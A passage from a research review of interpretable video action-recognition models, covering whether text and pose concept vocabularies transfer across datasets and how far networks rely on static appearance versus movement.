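The GPT-5 lists also allow a comparison between backbones, because the words stay much the same. On HMDB51, accuracy ranged from 62.8% with convolutional CLIP to 79.6% with Perception Encoder L. Knab and colleagues don't compare the ranking of concepts between backbones, but one of their checks suggests that it can change. They counted how often the top concept was nearly the name of a class, such as "kick" for the class "kick", which would explain almost nothing. On Breakfast, this happened in 27.5% of explanations with convolutional CLIP and 65.5% with the small CLIP transformer. On HMDB51, the figures were 76.9% and 90.3%. If they measured the similarity of words with each backbone's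 own text encoder, part of the difference comes from the change of encoder.

Accuracy on its own is weak evidence that a vocabulary has carried over. Knab and colleagues asked GPT-5 for five different lists per dataset and found that accuracy changed only moderately. There is also a mathematical reason for caution. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and two phrases have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The scores are then

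- 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.60
- 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

These two scores determine the original embedding exactly, whatever the phrases mean. Real embeddings usually have about a thousand numbers, so scores for two thousand varied phrases could preserve nearly all the information in them. The classifier might then use that information in ways that don't depend on what the phrases mean. MoTIF's training discourages this by penalising the use of many concepts, but testing a vocabulary of irrelevant words, such as legal terms, would be a useful control on any dataset.

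### Generic words for cooking videos

*Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (Yoshiyama, Wang and Nakashima, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Yoshiyama and colleagues classified YouCook2, a set of YouTube cooking videos about five minutes long, into 89 recipes. As in MoTIF, Perception Encoder scores every concept in every short segment. But an ordinary transformer then mixes the concepts freely, so their contributions can't be read off directly. Yoshiyama and colleagues instead set one concept to zero and measure how far the probability of the correct class falls.

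YouCook2 comes with a written description of each cooking step. The language model Qwen3 extracted 8,973 objects and actions, such as "maple syrup" and "mince ginger", from the training descriptions. For comparison, Yoshiyama and colleagues asked a language model to list more than 1,000 cooking actions or ingredients without giving it anything from YouCook2. It produced 1,895 concepts.

| Vocabulary | Concepts | Accuracy (%) |
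|---|---|---|
| From YouCook2 descriptions | 8,973 | 89.5 |
| Generic cooking concepts | 1,895 | 86.6 |
| No concepts (video features only) | – | 90.7 |

Accuracy is 2.9 points lower with the generic list, a difference of about six videos if the figures refer to the 210 test videos. Both accuracies are averages over ten training runs, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the gap. The gap could still change with a different set of test videos.

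Yoshiyama and colleagues point out that the lists differ in size as well as in source. Larger lists did better in MoTIF's tests on HMDB51 with convolutional CLIP, where 51 concepts gave 56.1%, 217 gave 63.8% and 657 gave 66.2%. The benefit shrinks as the list grows, but some of the 2.9 points could still come from having nearly five times as many concepts. Training again with 1,895 concepts drawn at random from the YouCook2 list would settle this.

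The YouCook2 list may also have an advantage because some of its concepts nearly name the dish. It includes "wrap a hot dog", and a fuller version of the vocabulary includes "dissolve some miso and add it to the soup", which was the top concept for a video of miso soup. A generic list would contain fewer such concepts. If that explains the gap in accuracy, the generic concepts may be better explanations even though they score lower.

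The test also covers only cooking, the subject of both the generic list and YouCook2, so we can't tell from it how a cooking vocabulary would do on sports. Yoshiyama and colleagues trained a new classifier for the generic list, which could give every concept a new weight, and they don't compare which concepts mattered under the two vocabularies. Accuracy could be the same even if "add miso" were decisive with one list and "tofu" with the other.

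They also varied the level of detail. The most detailed vocabulary used the step descriptions word for word, the middle one used verb phrases, and the simplest used objects and actions. They tested all three on YouCook2 and on 44 classes of household activity from ActivityNet, another collection of web videos. Here are the results when the classifier keeps only the 20 highest-scoring concepts in each segment (20 objects and 20 actions for the simplest vocabulary):

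| Vocabulary | YouCook2 (%) | ActivityNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions | 88.8 | 93.5 |
| Verb phrases | 89.3 | 93.0 |
| Objects and actions | 89.5 | 93.3 |
| No concepts | 90.7 | 94.3 |

The amount of detail in the text concepts makes almost no difference on either dataset. This is encouraging for reuse, because "chop onion" is likely to apply to more videos than a full sentence about one recipe. Yoshiyama and colleagues suspect that Perception Encoder captures little beyond the main verb and object. If so, the result is partly due to the encoder. Results might differ on SSv2, since its classes often depend on small words such as "into" and "behind".

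Accuracy on YouCook2 fell to between 72% and 76% when the classifier received the scores for all concepts instead of only the top ones, perhaps because thousands of irrelevant scores outweighed the useful ones.

Removing even the most important concept had little effect, lowering the probability of the correct class by about 0.007 for the miso soup video and 0.06 for a video of spaghetti and meatballs. The vocabulary has so many similar phrases that others can make up for the one removed. Redundancy also made individual concepts seem less important in video transformers. A ranking based on such small changes in probability may not hold with a different vocabulary.

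Yoshiyama and colleagues could have tested transfer directly by using the YouCook2 vocabulary on ActivityNet and the ActivityNet vocabulary on YouCook2, keeping the same encoder and retraining only the small transformer. Breakfast would be another good target, since it includes sandwich making and Kinetics-400 has a "making a sandwich" class. A researcher could carry over the weights for that class as well as the words, and test whether "bread" and "knife" matter as much in both datasets.

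### Concepts across kinds of image

Researchers have tested concept transfer more directly with still images. In *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) studied classifiers that learn their own concepts instead of starting from words. They wanted the concepts to work across domains, such as photographs and clip art of the same objects, and called this property concept interoperability.

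Their training method adds two things to an earlier design called SENN. It trains the network to assign similar concepts to altered copies of the same picture, and it pulls the concepts of each class towards a shared average across the two domains. The network trains on many pictures from one domain and a few from the other. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object, accuracy when transferring from art to clip art was 52.5% with SENN, 54.0% with an ordinary network and 58.7% with the new method. The new method was also the most accurate in most of the other transfers, usually by a smaller margin. Without the two additions, it did no better than SENN, so concepts that work across domains apparently have to be trained for, at least in these networks.

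Sinha and colleagues also measured how similar the concepts are for two pictures of the same class, by dividing the number of shared concepts by the total. On two sets of everyday objects, this overlap was between 0.21 and 0.31 with SENN and between 0.47 and 0.71 with their method. But a high overlap doesn't guarantee that the concepts will transfer to another dataset. A rival method, BotCL, had an overlap of 0.93 on one set of handwritten digits, yet it was only 17% accurate there after training mainly on another set. Evidently, it can give every picture of a class the same concepts even when those concepts aren't much use for recognising the class.

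Both results serve only as warnings for video. The networks had some pictures from the new domain during training, so the concepts weren't tested on completely unfamiliar data. Sinha and colleagues also set the number of concepts equal to the number of classes, so a concept can easily become little more than a class label. Some concepts still spanned classes, such as one that responded to round faces on both alarm clocks and rotary telephones. A video version of the test could use clips of the same actions from films and from home recordings.

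### Directions, gaze and driving

Some video tasks need concepts that vision-language models handle badly. In *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025) built a bottleneck model that predicts a driver's next manoeuvre, such as a left turn or a lane change. They argue that language models fail to capture the positions and directions that are essential in driving, so they had people label 1,568 clips using 17 explanations about the car and the road, such as "road is clear ahead on the left lane", and 15 about where the driver was looking.

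The model receives a video of the road and a video from the driver's gaze-tracking glasses. It groups similar features across frames, predicts the 17 road explanations from them, and predicts the manoeuvre from the explanations. Karuppasamy and colleagues report that transformer backbones were more interpretable than convolutional ones on this dataset. The bottleneck design therefore works outside action recognition, but this vocabulary would be harder to carry to another dataset than a list of words. On other driving footage, the trained network would have to recognise the concepts without new labels, and it had few examples of some of them. For instance, "Nearing an intersection and traffic light is green" occurred in only two right-turn clips.

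Even a perfectly recognised concept can play a different role in another dataset. For example, a clear lane on the left means something different where people drive on the right than where they drive on the left. The words and scores could carry over unchanged, but the weights on the concepts would have to change.

### One encoder behind every explanation

If MoTIF models trained separately on HMDB51 and UCF101 both explain archery by "bow", their agreement may reflect the encoder more than the datasets or the two classifiers, even though it looks like a finding that holds across datasets. The same encoder scored "bow" for both models, and it had learned to associate the word with archery scenes before either classifier was trained.

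MoTIF adds to the problem by giving Qwen the class label along with the video when it builds the vocabulary. Qwen can then list whatever usually goes with that label. For archery, it is likely to list a bow and an arrow whatever the dataset. An unexpected concept, such as the colour of a particular sports hall, may never enter the vocabulary, even if it separates the classes well. The explanation will then name a more plausible concept that scores highly in the same clips.

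The encoder's errors can repeat across datasets. If it gives "barber chair" a high score whenever someone sits down, it will probably do so in every dataset with seated people. Finding the same concept in three datasets because of such an error is no more convincing than finding it in one. Yoshiyama and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations inherit the encoder's errors and biases.

Changing the encoder would be a partial check, because two encoders are less likely to make the same mistakes. They may still share some, since many learned from similar pictures and captions on the web. A better check would be to have people mark where "bow" is visible in a few hundred windows from each dataset and measure how well the scores agree with their labels. CoDEx made a similar comparison, because its concepts came from people's explanations of each video. Its networks predicted those concepts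 fairly well. Given one video whose explanation mentioned a concept and one whose explanation didn't, they ranked the first higher 88% of the time on baseball and 86% on the general clips. Knab and colleagues didn't check MoTIF's concept scores against human labels, so it isn't known whether the scores are equally accurate on its four datasets.

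## Do findings about motion hold across datasets and models?

A single frame is enough to show an object such as a bow or a barber chair. A text-based explanation could therefore be right about every object in a clip without showing whether the classifier relies on movement or on still appearance. Researchers can use the same test for reliance on movement in any video network, which they can't do for a particular concept, so it is a good way to find out how far a finding holds across datasets and models.

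### Separating movement from appearance

In *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) call information static if a single frame can show it, such as colour, and dynamic if it takes several frames. Dynamic information includes more than motion, since the flashing of a stationary light is also dynamic. The researchers extended the study in *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022).

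Their measurement uses two kinds of paired clips:

- In a static pair, both clips contain the same frames, but in one of them the frames are in random order. The clips share their appearance but not their movement.
- In a dynamic pair, a program has repainted the same clip in two artistic styles. The colours and textures differ, but everything moves in the same way.

A unit here is one channel of a layer. For each unit, Kowal and colleagues average the activation over each clip, then calculate the correlation of these averages between the first and second clips of many pairs. If shuffling the frames hardly changes a unit's activation, its correlation for static pairs will be high. They classify a unit as static if its correlation is above 0.5 only for static pairs, dynamic if it is above 0.5 only for dynamic pairs, joint if it is above 0.5 for both, and residual if it is below 0.5 for both.

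They also calculate a static and a dynamic share for each layer as a whole:

share of F = exp(S_F) / [exp(S_static) + exp(S_dynamic) + exp(1)]

S is the correlation averaged over the layer's units, and the last term represents a pair of identical clips, whose correlation is always 1. (The published formula sums the correlations instead of averaging them, but identical clips would have a value of 1 only with an average.) With S_static = 0.95 and S_dynamic = 0.37, the static share is about 38% and the dynamic share about 21%.

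A dynamic share of 21% doesn't mean that 21% of the units respond to movement, because the share would be 16% even if S_dynamic were zero and S_static were 1.

Repainting also leaves objects' shapes mostly intact, so a unit that responds to the outline of a racket can count as dynamic. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate shape from movement. Comparisons between networks are therefore more informative than any single figure.

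### Most networks lean towards appearance

Kowal and colleagues first compared six networks trained on Kinetics-400, using repainted clips from ActivityNet. Three were single-stream convolutional networks (I3D, X3D and SlowOnly), two were transformers (TimeSformer and MViT), and the sixth was C2D, whose filters cover only height and width. All six were heavily biased towards static information, and almost all their final units were static or joint. I3D and SlowOnly had about the same dynamic share as C2D, even though their filters, unlike C2D's, can respond to movement.

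The exceptions came from SlowFast, a convolutional network with two branches. The slow branch processes a few widely spaced frames, while the fast branch processes many closely spaced ones and passes information to the slow branch. Only the fast branch, and a separately trained copy of it called FastOnly, had a substantial number of purely dynamic units. This held at thresholds above 0.5 too. Adding the fast branch also raised the slow branch's dynamic share by 3.3 percentage points, or by 2.6 points with a different frame rate.

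It isn't clear which feature of the fast branch is responsible. FastOnly reads 32 frames and SlowOnly reads eight, but FastOnly is also far smaller, with 0.6 million trainable parameters compared with 32.5 million. Testing a small network with SlowOnly's frame rate would help separate the two explanations.

The pattern across layers varies more between studies. In the two transformers, the dynamic share rose until about halfway through the network, then levelled off or fell slightly. Ponbagavathi and colleagues found in 2026 that newer transformers were most sensitive to frame order, relative to appearance, towards their final layers. In the tennis study, the moving racket also mattered most in late layers. These differences may come from the studies' different measures rather than from the networks, but the last layer may not be the best place to look for motion in every transformer.

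### What changed with the training data

To test the effect of the dataset, Kowal and colleagues trained SlowOnly and FastOnly on Kinetics-400, SSv2 and Diving48. Diving48's classes are types of dive that can differ by a single rotation or flip, and its creators designed the dataset so that still frames wouldn't be enough to tell them apart. The table shows the final-layer shares as percentages. The extended study has different figures for SSv2.

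| Training data | Dynamic, SlowOnly | Dynamic, FastOnly | Static, SlowOnly | Static, FastOnly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 21.4 | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.9 |
| Diving48 | 23.1 | 23.8 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| SSv2, first version | 28.2 | 31.6 | 30.7 | 21.9 |
| SSv2, extended version | 23.6 | 28.5 | 32.6 | 23.0 |

FastOnly has a higher dynamic share and a lower static share than SlowOnly in every row, though its dynamic share on Diving48 is only 0.7 points higher. SlowOnly is more static than dynamic in every row. FastOnly is also more static than dynamic on Kinetics and Diving48, but on SSv2 it is more dynamic than static. So video networks don't always lean towards appearance. The extended study also followed I3D during training and found that it leaned towards static information on Kinetics but was balanced on SSv2.

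The revision affects what can be concluded about training on SSv2. Working backwards from the shares, SlowOnly's average correlation for dynamic pairs was 0.37 on Kinetics. On SSv2 it was 0.62 in the first version but only 0.38 in the extended one. For FastOnly it was 0.57 on Kinetics, and on SSv2 it was 0.61 in the first version and 0.47 in the extended one. In both versions, the correlation for static pairs was much lower on SSv2 than on Kinetics, falling from 0.95 to about 0.7 for SlowOnly. It is therefore safer to conclude that networks trained on SSv2 are more sensitive to shuffling than to conclude that they respond more to what survives repainting.

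The comparison also varies the probe dataset along with the training data. Kowal and colleagues measured the SSv2 networks with repainted SSv2 clips and the Kinetics networks with repainted ActivityNet clips. If shuffling disrupts an SSv2 clip more than an ActivityNet clip, part of the difference between the networks would come from the clips. Running the same clips through all the networks would settle this.

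In a separate test that avoids the problem, the researchers trained and tested both networks on shuffled frames, so the networks had to classify without normal movement. Accuracy fell much more on SSv2 than on Kinetics or Diving48. They conclude that SSv2 is the best of the three datasets for testing whether a network can use movement. The smaller drop on Diving48 is surprising, but shuffled frames still show the diver's positions, which may be enough to identify many of the dives.

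### Other tasks and the effect of removing units

Kowal and colleagues also measured networks that outline objects in videos. The first group combines a picture with optical flow to find the main moving object. To make static pairs for these networks, the researchers distorted the flow instead of shuffling frames. They trained FusionSeg, one of these networks, on four datasets. In an early layer, the dynamic share was higher than the static share for all four (about 34% compared with 25%). In a late layer, the static share was higher for three datasets, and the two shares were nearly equal for TAO-VOS, where objects are less often in the centre of the frame. Whether FusionSeg has a higher dynamic share than static share therefore depends on the layer as much as on the data.

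VisTR, a transformer that outlines and labels several objects at once, encoded more static than dynamic information in every layer. In the version with the larger image network, the static share rose from 36.2% in the first layer to 38.3% in the last, while the dynamic share fell from 25.3% to 22.7%.

To test what the networks rely on, which these shares do not show, the researchers blanked units and measured the loss of performance. In a SlowFast network trained on SSv2, removing 70% of the dynamic units lowered accuracy by 5% more than removing the same number of static ones. In MATNet, another network that combines images with flow, removing 40% of the most static units from one late layer reduced performance to zero. This is surprising because the test videos showed camouflaged animals, which are hard to see unless they move. Units that this method classifies as static can evidently be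 essential for a task that requires motion.

A training experiment also shows that a network can have many more dynamic units without being much better at recognising actions. StaticDropout repeatedly switches off units that respond similarly to ordered and shuffled frames, which pushes the network to learn dynamic ones. In a 3D convolutional network trained on SSv2, the strongest setting in the results table raised the proportion of dynamic units from 10.7% to 80.0%, while accuracy barely changed (54.2% and 54.0%). Milder settings raised accuracy by about one point on SSv2 and 1.7 points on a version whose test clips show unfamiliar objects.

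### Newer video models

No one appears to have repeated the unit measurement on VideoMAE or V-JEPA, but later studies have examined related questions. *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that VideoMAE was less biased towards single frames than I3D when used to judge video quality. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) trained small classifiers on the features of newer models, then altered the test clips. Shuffling the frames lowered the score of LTX-Video, a video generator, by 49.2 points with one type of classifier. Replacing each clip with a single repeated frame lowered V-JEPA's score by up to 84.4 points.

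These large effects show that the features of newer models clearly can carry information about movement. However, the task involved physics, where a still frame is rarely enough. The classifiers had also learned from normal clips, so part of the effect may come from how strange the altered clips look. Kowal and colleagues avoided that problem by retraining on shuffled frames.

Other recent work suggests that the bias towards appearance persists. *SemanticMoments* (2026) argues that training a model to fill in or predict parts of a video still rewards it for preserving appearance even when the motion changes. *PixFoundation 2.0* (2025) tested language models that locate objects in videos and found that a still frame that merely suggested movement misled them, reducing their performance by almost half. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*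 (2025) proposes a training method to reduce this bias in TimeSformer. MoTIF's small losses on shuffled windows are also consistent with the bias, though that test left short movements intact.

The finding that has held up best is that networks tend to learn appearance when it is enough for the task, and movement when the labels require it. How strongly they do so depends on the network's design, but nobody has measured old and new models on the same scale.

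### Turning poses into concepts

Knowing that a classifier uses movement doesn't tell anyone which movement it uses. Words are a poor way to say so, because "swings the arm" fits a tennis serve, a punch and a baseball pitch. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PCBEAR*, instead represent a movement by the positions of a person's joints. PCBEAR is a concept bottleneck model that builds its concepts as follows:

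1. A pose estimator, a network that locates 17 joints such as elbows and knees, processes every frame of the training videos.
2. The method cuts each video's sequence of poses into short overlapping windows. A window of one frame gives a static concept, and a longer window gives a dynamic one. Ten frames would be a list of 340 numbers, two coordinates for each joint in each frame.
3. A clustering algorithm called FINCH groups similar windows from the whole dataset. Each group is a concept.
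4. The real window closest to the middle of the group serves as its picture, so a user sees a moving stick figure instead of a phrase.
5. Each training video gets a label of one for every concept that occurs in it and zero for the rest.

A linear layer then learns to predict these labels from the features of a frozen VideoMAE model, and a weighted sum of the concept scores gives the class. The pose estimator is needed only for training.

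Lee and colleagues tested PCBEAR on KTH, on Penn Action (2,326 videos of 15 actions) and on 49 classes from HAA500, a large collection of short human actions. The first two columns of the table show accuracy for VideoMAE without concepts and for a text bottleneck. The text and pose bottlenecks in the middle columns both have 30 concepts for KTH, 80 for Penn Action and 300 for HAA500.

| Dataset | No concepts | Text | Static poses | Dynamic poses | Best result with dynamic poses |
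|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH, five classes | 96.5 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| Penn Action | 95.3 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| HAA500, 49 classes | 79.6 | 77.6 | 81.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

The researchers conclude that dynamic poses work better than static ones, but this depends on the dataset and the number of concepts. On Penn Action and HAA500, dynamic poses do better when each type can have as many concepts as it needs, while static poses do better when the numbers are equal. On KTH, dynamic poses do better with equal numbers, and static poses are slightly ahead only when there are 3,324 of them.

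The choice of classes may also favour posture. Lee and colleagues selected the 49 HAA500 classes by hand as actions that depend on temporal context, but 12 of them are yoga positions, and others, such as the plank and the handstand, are also poses that a photograph can show. They dropped jogging from KTH because it overlaps with walking and running. Those three actions differ mainly in speed, so jogging would have been a useful test of whether the concepts capture movement.

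### Separating motion, objects and scenes

A stick figure can't show a racket or a swimming pool, so the same research group added objects and scenes in DANCE, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe in *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*. For motion, DANCE uses only poses from short clips around key frames, which it detects from large changes in the pixels. It discards sequences in which the pose estimator has low confidence or the joints jump too far between frames, then clusters the rest.

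Given the name of each class, GPT-4o lists the objects and scenes that usually go with it. A network that matches video with text then scores every training video for each item on the list. DANCE learns to predict motion, object and scene concepts in separate layers and adds up their weighted scores. An explanation can therefore attribute a prediction of "bench press" partly to lifting and lowering movements and partly to a bench.

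The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the second row, the objects and scenes are the same as in DANCE, but GPT-4o describes the movements in words.

| Model | KTH | Penn Action | HAA500, 100 classes | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 89.7 | 97.8 | 73.5 | 88.4 |
| Movements in words | 89.9 | 97.7 | 65.3 | 83.7 |
| DANCE | 91.1 | 98.1 | 70.7 | 87.5 |

Replacing the descriptions with poses improved accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 5.4 points. This is the clearest evidence for pose concepts, because the other two types of concept stayed the same. Restricting the model to concepts had a less consistent effect. DANCE scored slightly higher than the unrestricted model on KTH and Penn Action but 2.8 points lower on HAA500.

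Every result for PCBEAR and DANCE comes from a VideoMAE backbone, so it isn't known whether the pattern would hold with another transformer or with a 3D convolutional network. Changing the backbone would be easier for these methods than for concept activation vectors, because the pose labels come from the videos rather than from the network. A researcher could keep the concepts and retrain only the layers that use them.

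### What the users preferred

Lee and colleagues also showed people a video with two explanations of the model's prediction and asked which one better helped them understand it. They compared DANCE with three alternatives: VTCD, a bottleneck with concepts from GPT-4o, and a bottleneck with attributes that experts had defined for UCF101. In each comparison, more than 70% of the answers rated DANCE slightly or much better.

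In a second study, participants saw a concept next to six clips in which it was the strongest, and rated from one to five how well the concept matched the movement. Pose concepts averaged 4.3, expert attributes 3.4 and GPT-4o's descriptions 2.3.

These studies show that people find the pose concepts clear, but not that the explanations are faithful. A stick figure swinging a club will look right next to six golf clips even if the network recognised the clips by their grass. DANCE's concept layer receives all of VideoMAE's features, including those for the background, and is trained to predict the pose label using whichever features help. If nearly everyone who makes a golf swing in the training videos is standing on grass, the "golf swing" score may partly depend on the grass. The separate layers keep the names of the concepts apart, but they don't guarantee that each score depends only on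 its own type of evidence.

PCBEAR and DANCE each test whether frame order matters by playing a video backwards. Reversing a clip of someone lifting a barbell overhead changed PCBEAR's prediction from "clean and jerk" to "squat". Reversing a clip of someone bowing changed DANCE's prediction to "burpee", with a standing-up movement among the top concepts. These two examples show that order can affect the prediction, but showing how often it does would require a count over a whole test set.

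### Reuse on other videos

Neither study applied pose concepts from one dataset to another, since each dataset had its own clusters. In the closest test, Lee and colleagues ran DANCE on a version of UCF101 with altered backgrounds. For "volleyball spiking", a fitting motion concept was active in the altered clips, but the classifier had given it a weight of 0. Changing the weight to 1 corrected 98 mistakes and introduced one. After similar changes for golf and tennis swings, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 82.0% without retraining.

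The volleyball concept was therefore present in the new footage but didn't affect the prediction until someone changed its weight. The original background may have been enough to identify volleyball, which would explain why training gave the movement no weight. The test also suggests that the concept's score didn't depend entirely on the background. But the people and their movements were the same as in UCF101, so the test doesn't show whether the concept would work for other players filmed from other angles.

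A direct test wouldn't need new labels, because Penn Action and the 49 HAA500 classes both include the jumping jack, the baseball swing and the tennis serve. A researcher could assign each pose window from HAA500 to the nearest Penn Action concept, then check whether the same concepts occur in the same actions and receive similar weights. Camera angle would be one obstacle, because the joint positions are two-dimensional and the same serve looks different from the side and from behind.

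Pose concepts also need a visible person and a pose estimator that works. When DANCE discards an unreliable sequence, it doesn't label the movement in it as present, so the network may learn that the movement is absent when the estimator failed to track it. This would happen more often in crowded or dark footage.

Skeleton-based concepts are poorly suited to clips about objects. Many SSv2 clips show hands moving things, often with the rest of the body out of view, and a skeleton can't show whether a cup moved left or right or whether something fell behind a box. Neither PCBEAR nor DANCE was tested on SSv2, although movement mattered most there in Kowal's shuffling test. Concepts based on the paths of moving points, as in TraCE, could cover objects as well as people.
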